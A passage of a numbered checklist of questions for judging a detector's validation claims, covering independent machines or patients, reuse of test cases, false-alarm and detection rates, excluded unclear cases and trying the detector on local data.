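5. **How many separate machines or patients were in the test?** Thousands of readings may come from a handful of machines.
6. **Did the developer use the test cases to choose anything?** This includes the threshold, the settings and the version of the model.
7. **What was the false-alarm rate on new normal cases?** The target rate is not enough, and the normal cases should come from conditions like yours.
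8. **What was the detection rate at each level?** Ask for the counts, work out the intervals, and recalculate the overall rate for your own mix of cases.
9. **How many missed cases scored like typical normal ones?** A human review of doubtful cases won't find these.
10. **What happened to unclear cases?** If the developer left them out, ask how many there were and count them as errors to see how much the results change.
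11. **Can you try the detector on your own cases?** Run it on at least 300 independent normal cases and as many confirmed mild ones as you can find. If the developer has tested only severe cases and you have no mild ones, treat the detection rate for mild cases as unknown.
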